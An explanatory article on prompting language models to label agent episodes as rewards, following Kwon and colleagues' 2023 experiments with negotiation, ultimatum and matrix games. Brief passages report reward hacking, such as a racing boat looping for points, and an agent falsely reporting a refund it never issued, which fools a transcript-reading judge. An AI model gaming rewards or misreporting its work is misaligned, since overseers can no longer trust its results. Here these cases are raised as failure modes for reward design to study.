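# Prompting language models to score agent behavior against a user's stated objective

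## Rewards, episodes and labels: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error from a numerical score of its behavior, called the reward. Programmers normally write the reward function, the rule that produces this score, by hand. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) proposes using a large language model instead, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The user describes an objective in ordinary words or gives a few judged examples, and the model labels the agent's behavior as a success or a failure. The trained agent serves its user only to the extent that these labels match the ones the user would have given.

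### The learning loop

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action according to its policy, a rule (now usually a neural network) that assigns a probability to every available action. The environment returns a reward and a new state, and the agent adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. The standard formulation, as in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also includes a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones.

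An episode is one complete run of the agent through its task. In a negotiation over who gets which books, hats and balls, the state is the offers so far, an action is the next offer or an acceptance, and the episode runs from the first offer to a deal or a breakdown.

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that Kwon and colleagues used for their negotiating agents, shows the update in a simple form. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) breaks this kind of update into parts. The agent first plays out a whole episode with its current policy. For each time step t the algorithm adds up the rewards from t to the end of the episode, discounting the later ones, and calls the sum the return, Gₜ. It then shifts the policy's parameters in the direction

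Σₜ Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave, in state sₜ, to the action the agent took. The gradient ∇ points towards parameter values that make this action more likely, and the return sets how hard to push. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the effect is that actions leading to high returns become more probable and actions leading to low returns less so.

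Suppose the only reward is a 1 or a 0 at the end of the episode. Under the basic formula, a 1 makes every action in that episode somewhat more likely, including the bad ones, and a 0 changes nothing. Practical versions often subtract an average return first, so a 0 makes those actions less likely. In both versions, the reward is the only part of the update that reflects what the user wanted.

### Why the reward is hard to write

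For some tasks the reward is obvious, as in chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as 0. For others it is hard to define. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is far from clear which function would indicate that the egg has been scrambled.

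It is often harder to write a reward for how an agent behaves than for the result it achieves. Kwon and colleagues give the example of people who send an agent to negotiate their salary. A working mother who needs a livable wage may want the agent to be stubborn, while a new hire who hopes for good relations with the company may want it to be versatile. A reward for the final salary is easy to write. A reward for versatility is much harder, and one written for the new hire wouldn't suit the mother. The researchers needed an exact rule for their tests, so they counted an agent as versatile if it never made the same proposal twice. An agent could satisfy that rule by changing one item at a time and conceding nothing important, and a user who asks for versatility could easily mean something else.

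A reward rule that nearly matches the designer's intention can still fail badly, because the agent optimizes the rule and has no access to the intention. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) separate two kinds of failure in *Inverse Reward Design*. A negative side effect occurs when the designer leaves something out. For example, a robot drives through lava because its designer thought only of grass and dirt. In reward hacking, the agent scores well in a way that defeats the purpose, like the boat in a racing game that loops in place to collect points instead of winning the race. Designers often respond by adjusting the reward until the behavior looks right. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) argue in *Active Inverse Reward Design* that this guarantees good behavior only in the training environment.

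### Earlier substitutes for a hand-written reward

Christiano and colleagues had people judge an agent's behavior. A contractor watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network, called the reward model, learned to assign rewards to behavior that predicted these choices. If its total rewards for the two clips were R₁ and R₂, it put the probability that the person prefers the first clip at exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). The agent trained on these rewards at the same time. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots came close to agents trained on the real reward. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. The human work took between 30 minutes and five hours. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, although the researchers had no existing reward for that behavior.

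The method needed these judgments throughout training. In a test that used only simulated judgments from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

Inverse reward design, published later the same year, keeps the hand-written reward but treats it as evidence of what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to pick rewards that produce good behavior in the environment they have in mind. The robot can then reason backwards to the rewards that the designer may have meant. If her training environment contained no lava, a reward that penalizes lava explains her choice as well as one that ignores it, and a cautious robot, planning for the worst of the candidates, drives around. For this the robot needs a reward that somebody has already written, a model of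 the training environment, and a set of candidate rewards that includes something near the true one. The caution has a cost too, as the researchers concede, since the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. (Their name for the designer's written reward is "proxy reward". In the work on prompted language models the same term means the number that the model's answer yields, usually 0 or 1.)

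*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) describes the closest precursor to a prompted labeler, a classifier trained to judge whether a state of a small grid world satisfies an instruction such as "build an L-like shape from red blocks". Many arrangements satisfy that instruction, and a hand-written reward would have to recognize them all. The classifier's positive examples were instructions paired with finished arrangements, and its negative examples were states the agent had reached. The agent received a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's estimated probability of success was above one half.

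On instructions about spatial relations, such as putting a red circle above a blue square, the agent reached a success rate of 99.5%. Its best performance required more than 100,000 example goal states, and with 8,000 it reached only 60%. For the vaguer task of building shapes, the researchers deliberately wrote no reward function and checked 200 episodes by eye. The agent had built the right shape in 58% of them.

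A prompted language model needs far less from the user. Kwon and colleagues fixed the prompt once, before training, and included at most ten judged examples (three in the negotiations, none in some other games). They did not collect a stream of comparisons, give the labeler a written reward to interpret, or train a new classifier. A language model has already learned from its training text much of what the words of an instruction mean, which Bahdanau and colleagues had to teach through examples. It may not have learned what this particular user means by those words.

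### Few-shot and zero-shot prompting

A prompt is the text that a language model receives as input. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, set out the usual terms for different kinds of prompt. A few-shot prompt contains some worked examples followed by a new case, and the model continues the pattern. For example, given several English sentences with their French translations and then another English sentence, the model will probably translate it into French. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's parameters, unlike fine-tuning, which typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples for each task.

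Including examples in the prompt generally helped. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no example, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Examples often helped larger models more. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, so a prompt with three judged negotiations has few by their standard.

For a labeler, a worked example is the record of an episode with the verdict "yes" or "no". The user may add an explanation, which is a short reason for the verdict. A zero-shot prompt only describes or names the objective, for example by asking which outcomes of a game are Pareto-optimal (no player could do better without another doing worse). The better form depends on how much the objective's wording leaves open. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request for a table of world records in the 200-meter dash, where even a person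 would not know which columns to include. "Versatile" is much more open to interpretation. Examples narrow the meaning, but three examples still fit many different rules, and the model has to choose one.

The same researchers did not settle whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognizes one from its training. The difference matters for a labeler because recognition is enough for a textbook concept like Pareto-optimality, but if a user has a private idea of stubbornness, the prompt has to get the model to use that idea instead of the common one.

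Fine-tuning on human feedback improves zero-shot ability in particular, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), so results from the GPT-3 generation may understate what models can now do from a description alone. But *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says that how well a model learns from a prompt depends heavily on the prompt's quality.

### Measures of accuracy and agreement

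To check a labeler, experimenters often write an exact rule for the objective, called the ground-truth reward, and hide it from the model. Labeling accuracy is the share of episodes on which the labeler agrees with that rule or, where real users take part, with the user's own label. Agent accuracy, measured after training, is the share of cases in which the agent's behavior satisfies the ground-truth reward. When several outcomes are correct, a labeler that misses some of them has lower labeling accuracy but may still train the agent well, because the agent needs to find only one.

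Errors come in two kinds. The false positive rate is the share of true failures that the labeler passes, and the false negative rate is the share of true successes that it rejects. The classifier of Bahdanau and colleagues was lopsided in this respect. Early in training between 20% and 50% of its judgments were false positives, while false negatives stayed below 3%. (They appear to count both as shares of the rewards given, so these are not quite rates in the sense just defined.)

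Labelers with such differences can have the same plain accuracy. If 70 of 100 episodes are failures and 30 are successes, a labeler that always outputs "no" is right 70 times. A labeler that correctly labels 49 of the failures and 21 of the successes is also right 70 times.

| Measure | Always "no" | Right on 70% of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 30% |
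| False negative rate | 100% | 30% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 70% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.36 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on true successes and the accuracy on true failures, so guessing gives 50%. A labeler that always outputs "no" also gets (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%. An agent trained on that labeler's outputs gets a reward of 0 for everything it does, so it has no signal to learn from.

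Something similar happened in Kwon and colleagues' experiments. Their supervised baseline was a small classifier trained on the same judged examples that the language model got in its prompt. For the versatile style, about 70% of the true labels were negative, and the baseline answered "no" 96% of the time. Its labeling accuracy was similar to the language model's, but the agent trained on its labels did considerably worse.

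Cohen's kappa corrects for chance in a different way. It compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree if each kept the same proportion of "yes" and "no" but gave them out at random:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The second labeler in the table gives the label "yes" 42 times. Chance agreement is therefore 0.30 × 0.42 + 0.70 × 0.58 = 0.532, and κ = (0.70 − 0.532) / (1 − 0.532), or about 0.36. A kappa of 1 is complete agreement, 0 is chance agreement, and a negative value is worse than chance. Fleiss' kappa does the same for more than two raters. Researchers also use these statistics to measure agreement between people. This matters a great deal for an objective like "polite", because if two people who judge the same episodes agree only moderately, one cannot expect a labeler to match both.

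When raters give graded scores instead of a yes or no, researchers usually report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. A constant difference between the two sets doesn't affect it. If a person scores three episodes 2, 4 and 6 and a model scores them 5, 7 and 9, the correlation is 1. But if a score of 5 or more counts as success, the person passes one episode and the model passes all three.

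## How a prompt is turned into a reward

A language model reads and writes text, but a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a numerical reward. Kwon and colleagues connect the two with a pair of small programs, called parsers, that they write by hand for each task. One parser converts the agent's episode into text for the prompt. The other converts the model's answer into a 1 or a 0.

### The four parts of the prompt

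The prompt consists of four pieces of text, one after the other.

| Part | What it contains | Example from the negotiation task |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | The rules or the setting | Alice and Bob are dividing books, hats and balls |
| User's objective | Judged examples, or a description | Three negotiations, each with a verdict on whether Alice was stubborn and a short reason |
| Episode | A record of what the agent just did | The offers in order, the outcome and each side's points |
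| Question | Whether the episode satisfies the objective | Is Alice a stubborn negotiator? |

The user supplies only the objective, and during training only the episode changes. If f is the parser that writes the episode as text and g is the parser that reads the answer, the proxy reward is

r = g(LLM(task + objective + f(episode) + question))

where the plus signs join pieces of text. Each round of training then has five steps:

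1. The agent plays an episode with its current policy.
2. The parser f writes the episode as text, and the program inserts it into the prompt.
3. The language model answers the question.
4. The parser g converts the answer into a 1 or a 0.
5. The learning algorithm updates the agent with this number, and the next episode begins.

The learning algorithm receives only the number r, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can be used. For the single-move games, Kwon and colleagues used a deep Q-network (explained below) instead of REINFORCE.

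The labeler was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, with the temperature set to 0. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At 0 it always chooses the most probable word, so the same episode should get the same label every time.

### Reading the answer

The model usually answers "Yes" or "No", as in the judged examples, and the parser g searches the answer for one of these words. In the rare cases where it finds neither, Kwon and colleagues exclude the episode from both training and the calculation of labeling accuracy. Skipping the episode is fairer to the agent than a reward of 0, which would penalize it for the model's badly formed answer. But the reported accuracy then covers only episodes with readable answers, and if the unreadable answers come mostly from unusual episodes, the agent learns nothing from those episodes.

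In the matrix games, where the model had no examples to copy, its answers varied so much in form that the researchers read them by hand, which would be impractical in a long training run.

Newer prompts deal with this by prescribing the format. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge agents, includes a prompt with the user's instruction, the record of the agent's run and guidelines for judging. The model must explain its reasoning, then end with TRUE or FALSE in double square brackets, with nothing after it. A parser can find that string easily, even if the words "true" and "false" also appear in the explanation.

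### A worked example: the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a Proposer receives a sum of money and offers a share to a Responder. If the Responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. A Responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but experiments in behavioral economics have found that people often reject offers they consider unfair. People also differ in which offers they reject, which makes the game a convenient test of whether a labeler can capture one user's preference. Kwon and colleagues trained the agent to play the Responder.

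Suppose the sum is $100, the Proposer offers the agent $25, and the user wants the agent to reject offers under 30%. A prompt like those in Kwon and colleagues' experiment, with one judged example and an explanation, could read as follows, where P1 is the Proposer and P2 is the agent.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Task description | P1 and P2 are dividing $100. P1 offers a split. If P2 accepts, they divide the money that way. If P2 rejects, both get nothing. |
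| User's objective | P1 keeps $90 and offers P2 $10. P2 rejects. Did P2 respond as the user wants? Yes, because $10 is less than 30% of $100, so P2 should reject. |
| Episode | P1 keeps $75 and offers P2 $25. P2 rejects. |
| Question | Did P2 respond as the user wants? |

If the agent accepts instead, the last sentence of the episode becomes "P2 accepts" and the rest of the prompt stays the same. The next table gives the correct answer in each case and adds a $40 offer for comparison.

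| Offer | Agent's action | Correct answer | Reward | Money for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | Reject | Yes, because $25 is less than 30% of $100 | 1 | $0 |
| $25 | Accept | No, because P2 should reject less than 30% | 0 | $25 |
| $40 | Reject | No, because $40 is more than 30% of $100 | 0 | $0 |
| $40 | Accept | Yes, because $40 is more than 30% of $100 | 1 | $40 |

The agent gets its reward for doing what the user wants, so at $25 it earns the 1 by walking away with nothing.

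A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates, for each state and action, how much reward will follow. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. In this game the state is the proposed split and nothing happens after the first move, so training moves the estimate for the chosen action towards the label. Suppose both estimates at $25 start at 0.5 and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way. One rejection then raises the estimate for rejecting to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55, and one acceptance lowers the estimate for accepting to 0.45. Because one network produces the estimates for all offers, these updates also affect what the agent does at $24 or $26.

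Kwon and colleagues' actual prompts differ from this one in two ways that are relevant to the results. The sum being divided is $10, and the single-example prompt includes an explanation that the agent receives "$0.22 < $3" and should therefore reject. The researchers write that the prompt does not explicitly mention the user's objective, but a reader who knows that the sum is $10 can work out most of the rule from that explanation. Their ten-example prompt includes no explanations and no threshold.

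Their prompts also define a desirable outcome as one where P2 "punishes P1's selfish behavior". This definition fits rejections, the only kind of episode in the prompts they print, but it fits acceptances less well. An agent that accepts a fair $40 hasn't punished anyone, so a labeler that applies the definition literally could answer "No" to something the user wants. The neutral question in the example above avoids that problem.

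### What the episode text leaves out

The labeler can judge only what f includes in the text. According to Kwon and colleagues, the text may describe the final state, the last action, the whole episode or anything else the designer chooses. For the 30% rule, the text must include the offer, the total and the agent's response. A user who also cares about how the Proposer behaved in earlier rounds would need the text to cover those rounds too.

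In the negotiation task, the agents communicate by choosing from five moves (propose, insist, agree, disagree and end) instead of writing sentences. The first two moves include a list of items. A record of these moves can show that the agent Alice made the same offer five times, but not whether she was friendly, because the moves carry no tone. A labeler would have to base a "polite" label on the pattern of offers, which may not be what users had in mind.

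Agents that act on computers and phones raise a different difficulty, since the record of an episode leaves out much of what matters. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen et al., 2026) trains agents on Android phones in the cloud. A full reset takes several minutes, so between most episodes the system only returns to the home screen, and files or clipboard contents can carry over. If the task is to create a note and the note already exists, a labeler given only the final screen may credit the agent for work it didn't do.

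The record may also contain the agent's own account of events. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a judge that reads the record with a program that inspects the environment afterwards, for example the database of a simulated customer-service desk. An agent may report that it issued a refund that never went through. The program would find the refund missing, while a judge that relies on the agent's report would pass the episode. The paper proposes keeping the judge model unchanged and revising its written instructions using a small set of episodes whose true outcomes are known. This helps only when the record contains some sign of the failure.

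### Judging whole episodes or single steps

Giving a whole episode one label lets the user ask for behavior that no single move reveals. In one of Kwon and colleagues' judged examples, Alice asks for one book, one hat and four balls. Bob counters, she repeats her request, and he agrees. Alice is judged stubborn because she repeated her proposal, though neither request looks stubborn by itself. An ordinary reward function maps one state and one action to a number, so it can handle such an objective only if the state includes the history. The labeler can handle it as long as the history is in the text.

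A single 1 or 0 for a negotiation of up to 100 moves gives the agent little to learn from. Judging individual steps gives it more. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, asked a model which of two moments in a game showed more progress and trained a reward model on its choices. In a small grid world where the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, the resulting reward marked the key and the door as important steps. The agent reached a high success rate in a fraction of the time it needed with a single reward at the goal.

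Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, assign labels to steps by prompt. Their agents are themselves language models, which do household tasks in a text world, run simulated science experiments or shop on a simulated website. The labeling prompt contains the task and the record up to the current step, and asks for a short reason and one of three labels:

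| Label | Meaning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The step clearly brings the agent closer to finishing, or gathers information it later uses | +0.1 |
| Neutral | Neither clearly helpful nor harmful | 0 |
| Negative | A wasted or harmful step | −0.1 |

The setup differs from Kwon and colleagues' in several respects. The same model acts and labels, so the labeler changes as training goes on. The agent also reads each label and reason before it chooses its next action. And the objective is to complete the task, for which the environment already provides a reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. The total reward for an episode is

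R = R_env + λ · Σₜ rₜ

where R_env is the environment's reward, rₜ is the reward from the label at step t, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1.

The weight matters because the labels can add up to more than success is worth. With λ at 1, a failed episode with twelve positive steps scores 1.2, while a success with only neutral steps scores 1. Wang and colleagues therefore change λ during training. It stays at 0 for the first 40 training steps, rises to 1 by step 50, stays there until step 70 and then falls back towards 0. They compared this schedule with several alternatives. These are the success rates on the shopping site for the smallest of their three models:

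| Use of the labels | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No labels, environment reward only | 32.0% |
| Labels guide the agent's actions but give no reward | 49.2% |
| Labels also count as reward at full weight from the start | 39.7% |
| Full schedule without the final reduction | 53.2% |
| Full schedule | 56.3% |

Much of the gain came from letting the agent read the labels. Using the labels as a reward did harm early on, when the model still evaluated its own steps poorly, but helped later. Kwon and colleagues' labeler has no such warm-up period and no environment reward to correct it, so its labels have to be good from the first episode.

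Step labels suit objectives that break down into progress towards a goal, but they suit a negotiation style less well. Alice becomes stubborn when she makes the same offer a second time, and a labeler could mark that step if it saw the record so far. But "versatile", as Kwon and colleagues define it, depends on something never happening in the whole negotiation, so there is no particular step to reward.

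### Yes, no and the degrees in between

Kwon and colleagues list the binary reward as a limitation and suggest using the probabilities that the model gives to each word. Before it produces an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. One natural way to get a graded score from them is

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.54 and "no" 0.36 for one episode, and 0.95 and 0.01 for another. At temperature 0, the model answers "yes" both times, so both episodes get a reward of 1. The graded scores are 0.60 and 0.99, so an agent trained on them would learn to prefer behavior like that in the second episode. The probabilities also show which episodes are hard for the labeler and might therefore be worth showing to the user.

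The score measures how confident the model is in its answer, which may have little to do with how well the episode satisfies the user. For a user with a 30% threshold, rejecting $29 out of $100 is just as right as rejecting $5, but a labeler that is less sure about $29 would give that rejection a lower reward. Confidence and satisfaction may be more closely related for "versatile", since clear cases of versatility are probably also strong ones. When a prompt asks for reasoning first, the probability of "yes" carries little information, because the model is almost certain to answer "yes" once it has written that $25 is less than $30. One could instead sample several answers at a higher temperature and average them, but that multiplies the number of queries.

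Other systems get their grades differently. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) compares several ways of scoring language agents. One is a prompt that asks a general model for a 0 or a 1. Another uses a model trained specifically to give rewards, whose output layer produces four numbers, z₁ to z₄. The score is

1 + σ(z₁) + σ(z₂) + σ(z₃) + σ(z₄)

where σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The total always lies between 1 and 5 and can take any value in between, such as 3.2. This avoids rounding to a whole grade, but it requires a trained reward model.

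Another option is to ask the model directly for a number. Klissarov and colleagues compared rewards obtained this way with rewards learned from the model's pairwise choices. The direct numbers worked nearly as well on short web tasks but far worse on NetHack, a long and open-ended dungeon game. The model was scoring the agent's situation during play, so the result is only indirect evidence about judging finished episodes.

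Some current systems ask the judge for a graded verdict and then reduce it to pass or fail. The judge in *ParaAgent* (2026), a system for training agents that use several tools at once, answers YES, PARTIAL or NO, and the training reward treats PARTIAL as NO. On 100 human-annotated records, the judge's verdicts after this conversion agreed with the human labels 89% of the time on quality, 83% on faithfulness and 81% on utility. These were "gold" records, presumably mostly good ones, so a judge that passed nearly everything might also have agreed often. The strict conversion keeps the agent from settling for half-finished work, but it also gives an agent that has learned to do half the job no more reward than one that does nothing.

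### Asking for reward code instead

A language model can also write the reward function as a program, which then scores the agent without further help from the model. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, do this in two stages. When a user asks a simulated robot dog to stand on two feet, one prompt has the model fill in a template that describes the motion: torso upright at 90 degrees, body at 0.7 meters, front feet off the ground. A second prompt has it turn the description into code that sets the parameters of a reward of the form

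R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Here rᵢ measures how far the robot is from one target ψᵢ, such as a body height of 0.7 meters, nᵢ turns that gap into a penalty, and wᵢ is its weight. With a squared penalty and a weight of 1, a body height of 0.3 meters costs 0.16 and a height of 0.6 meters costs only 0.01. The robot therefore gets credit for every bit of progress, where a yes-or-no label would give it nothing until it stood up. The system completed 90% of 17 tasks, against 50% for a baseline that combined ready-made skills. (A planning program found the movements, so there was no reinforcement learning in this case.)

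*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the model the goal and a Python-style description of the environment, and the model writes the whole reward function itself. For pushing a chair to a marked spot, the code rewards the robot for getting close to the chair and subtracts points if the chair tips too far. The system runs each program to catch errors, which reduced the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, agents trained with these rewards did about as well as, or better than, agents trained with rewards written by experts.

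The main advantage of code is that, once written, it takes almost no computation to score an episode. Yu and colleagues object to prompted labelers because these labelers need many queries during training. With a 500-word prompt, a run of 10,000 episodes would have the model process five million words. To limit queries in the ultimatum game, Kwon and colleagues asked GPT-3 to judge only 50 proposals, in batches, and used the saved answers as rewards while their agents trained for 10,000 steps. In the matrix games, they listed all four outcomes in one prompt and asked which satisfied the objective, so the prompt contained no episode. Saved answers work when there are few possible episodes. Negotiations rarely repeat exactly, so the labeler had to judge them during training, though each run used only 250 starting situations.

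Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, point out that good reward code often takes human intervention, many queries or repeated training runs. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, a user asked a four-legged robot to lie down and it ended up the wrong way round. The user had to watch a video of the trained agent and explain the mistake before the system could rewrite the code and train again. Vague instructions cause a similar problem for a labeler, but the user can catch some misunderstandings before training by checking its labels on a few sample episodes.

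Code is also easier to inspect. A programmer can find the exact angle at which the penalty starts in the chair reward, whereas a labeler's rule is not written down. One can read the prompt, the verdicts and the reasons given for them, but a plausible reason for one verdict does not show how the labeler will judge the next episode. But users who can't program may find a verdict with a reason easier to check than a page of code.

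The choice of method depends mainly on whether the objective can be expressed in quantities the program can access. Klissarov and colleagues found that the success of reward code depended heavily on whether the environment supplied such quantities. Heights, distances and angles are easy to use in code, but no variable in a negotiation records whether Alice was considerate. *CoRe* (2026), which compares several of these methods on robot tasks, notes that generated code requires the environment's own code, whereas scores and preferences from a model require only a task description and images of the agent.

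By this standard, code should score the ultimatum game. The 30% rule takes one line of code, which would make no arithmetic mistakes and need no queries to a language model. A program can also easily check for "versatile" and "stubborn" behavior as Kwon and colleagues define it, because both depend on whether an offer repeats. Prompting a language model is meant for objectives without exact rules, where scores can be checked only against the user's own judgment.

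## Experiments with the ultimatum game and matrix games

Objectives with exact rules are still useful for testing a labeler, and Kwon and colleagues began with single-move games. In the ultimatum game, the labeler had to learn one person's preference from judged examples. In the matrix games, it had to apply a concept of fairness or efficiency without any examples.

### Five users for the ultimatum game

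The researchers constructed five objectives for the agent, which plays the Responder and accepts or rejects the proposed split.

| Objective | What the agent should reject |
|---|---|
| Low percentage | Offers under 30% of the sum |
| High percentage | Offers under 60% of the sum |
| Low payoff | Unfair offers under $10 |
| High payoff | Unfair offers under $100 |
| Inequity aversion | Anything but exactly 50% |

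They imagine the 30% user as a student and the 60% user as someone wealthier, who can presumably afford to turn money down. The payoff objectives concern only unfair offers, though the description does not define "unfair".

The argument for using examples is that people may not know their exact limit, say 32.4%, but can tell whether they would be happy with a particular split. One version of the prompt therefore contained ten randomly generated proposals, each with the Responder's action and a "yes" or "no" verdict, but no explanations. Another version contained one of these examples and a short explanation. The 30% and 60% users judged the same proposals, so the labeler could distinguish between them only by their verdicts.

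The test used another 50 random proposals. GPT-3's stored labels for these proposals also served as the agent's rewards. The description suggests that the agent saw only these 50 proposals during its 10,000 training steps, which would mean it saw each about 200 times. The supervised baseline was a network with one hidden layer of 32 units, and it received its examples as numbers instead of text. The researchers kept the version that did best on the 50 test proposals, which gave the baseline a small unfair advantage because test data should normally not influence that choice.

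These are the averages across the objectives:

| Source of the reward | Labeling accuracy | Agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Supervised baseline | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Exact rule | – | 1.00 |

An accuracy of 0.91 amounts to four or five wrong labels in 50. The agents trained on the exact rule made almost no mistakes, so the other agents' mistakes came almost entirely from their labels, not from the learning algorithm.

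### Ten verdicts or one reason

With ten examples, the task is easy, and GPT-3 and the small classifier labeled about equally well. Suppose the ten offers, out of $100, are $4, $13, $22, $27, $36, $48, $55, $67, $81 and $93. The 30% user rejects the first four and accepts the rest, so any threshold above $27 and up to $36 fits her decisions. A learner that chose $36 would wrongly reject only offers from $30 to just under $36, which is about 3 in 50 if the offers are evenly spread.

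Kwon and colleagues don't say whether their averages combine both versions of the prompt. But since the two methods did about equally well with ten examples, the gap between 0.91 and 0.67 must come from the prompt with one example, where only GPT-3 stayed accurate.

That comparison is less even than it looks. The single example that the researchers print, a rejected offer of $0.22 out of $10, fits the 30% user, the 60% user and anyone else with a threshold above 2.2%. Only the explanation, with its $3 limit, tells them apart, and the classifier could not read it because it took only numbers. (Without the explanation, GPT-3's labeling accuracy also fell sharply.)

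The experiment is good evidence that a language model can apply a reason given in words to new cases. This is useful because it's easier for a user to give one reason than to judge dozens of episodes. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model can work out a preference from verdicts alone, because a tiny classifier did that just as well.

Both methods labeled every proposal correctly for the user who accepts only an equal split, and the researchers left this result out of their charts because they considered it trivial. Exactly equal splits are probably rare among random proposals, so a labeler that always chose rejection would probably have been right about nearly all of them.

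### The Fehr–Schmidt model

Kwon and colleagues intended their objectives to reflect preferences that earlier research had found in people. The best-known model of such preferences comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. They assume that people dislike inequality, especially when they are on the losing side of it. If a person receives x and the other player receives y, the value of the outcome to her is

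U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The weight α measures how much she minds being behind, and β how much she minds being ahead. Economists often call these envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β ≤ α and 0 ≤ β < 1. They exclude β = 1 because a person with that weight would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce her lead by a dollar, which they find implausible.

Rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing, so its value is 0. Let s be the share of the sum that the Responder is offered. If s is below one half, the Proposer keeps 1 − s and she is behind by 1 − 2s. She accepts if

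s − α(1 − 2s) > 0, which means s > α / (1 + 2α)

With α = 0.75, the threshold is 0.75 / 2.5 = 0.30, the same as the 30% user's. The next table shows her calculation for $100 with β = 0.5.

| Offer | Position | Value of accepting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $60 behind | 20 − 0.75 × 60 = −25 | Reject |
| $30 | $40 behind | 30 − 0.75 × 40 = 0 | Indifferent |
| $40 | $20 behind | 40 − 0.75 × 20 = 25 | Accept |
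| $50 | Equal | 50 | Accept |
| $60 | $20 ahead | 60 − 0.5 × 20 = 50 | Accept |

As α grows, the threshold gets closer to 50% but never reaches it. At an equal split both inequality terms are zero, so accepting is worth $50 whatever the weights are. Rejecting wouldn't make the outcome more equal, since both players would get $0 instead of $50. The 60% user rejects the equal split anyway, so her preference can't be inequity aversion in this sense. She may want to come out ahead, or she may have a minimum amount she will accept.

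The "inequity aversion" user doesn't fit the model either, despite the name. He would reject $51 out of $100 because it is a dollar more than half. A person in the model rejects a share s above one half only if β is greater than s / (2s − 1), which is 3 for an offer of $60 and 25.5 for an offer of $51.

The threshold in the model is a share of the sum, so a single α can match a fixed dollar threshold for only one sum. A $10 threshold is 25% of $40, which takes an α of 0.5, but only 10% of $100, which takes an α of 0.125. A user who keeps the $10 threshold for both sums would have to become less envious as the stakes rise.

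The 60% user, who rejects equal splits, is arguably the better test case, because a labeler has to get that preference from the prompt, whereas it might get the 30% user right from common ideas about fairness. But success with constructed rules like these doesn't show that a labeler can capture people's actual preferences.

### Real offers and real responders

Real preferences are more varied than the five rules. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined estimates from 40 articles and found an average α of 0.467. By the formula, that gives a threshold of about 24%, so the 30% user is a little more demanding than average. The estimates varied widely between people and between studies, and about 40% of the α values were zero or negative.

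CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, part of an economics textbook, compares Kenyan farmers with students in the United States. When the offer was 20%, 90% of the farmers and 35% of the students rejected it. At 30%, the figures were 48% and 15%. Nobody in either group rejected an equal split.

CORE Econ reports that some people rejected offers of more than half in experiments in Papua New Guinea, where accepting a large gift may create a debt that is hard to repay. *Why people reject advantageous offers* describes a group experiment in China in which 53% of responders said they would accept some offer but reject a higher one. Their reasons included moral concerns and a dislike of certain numbers. The user who insists on exactly half is therefore less far-fetched than the Fehr–Schmidt model implies.

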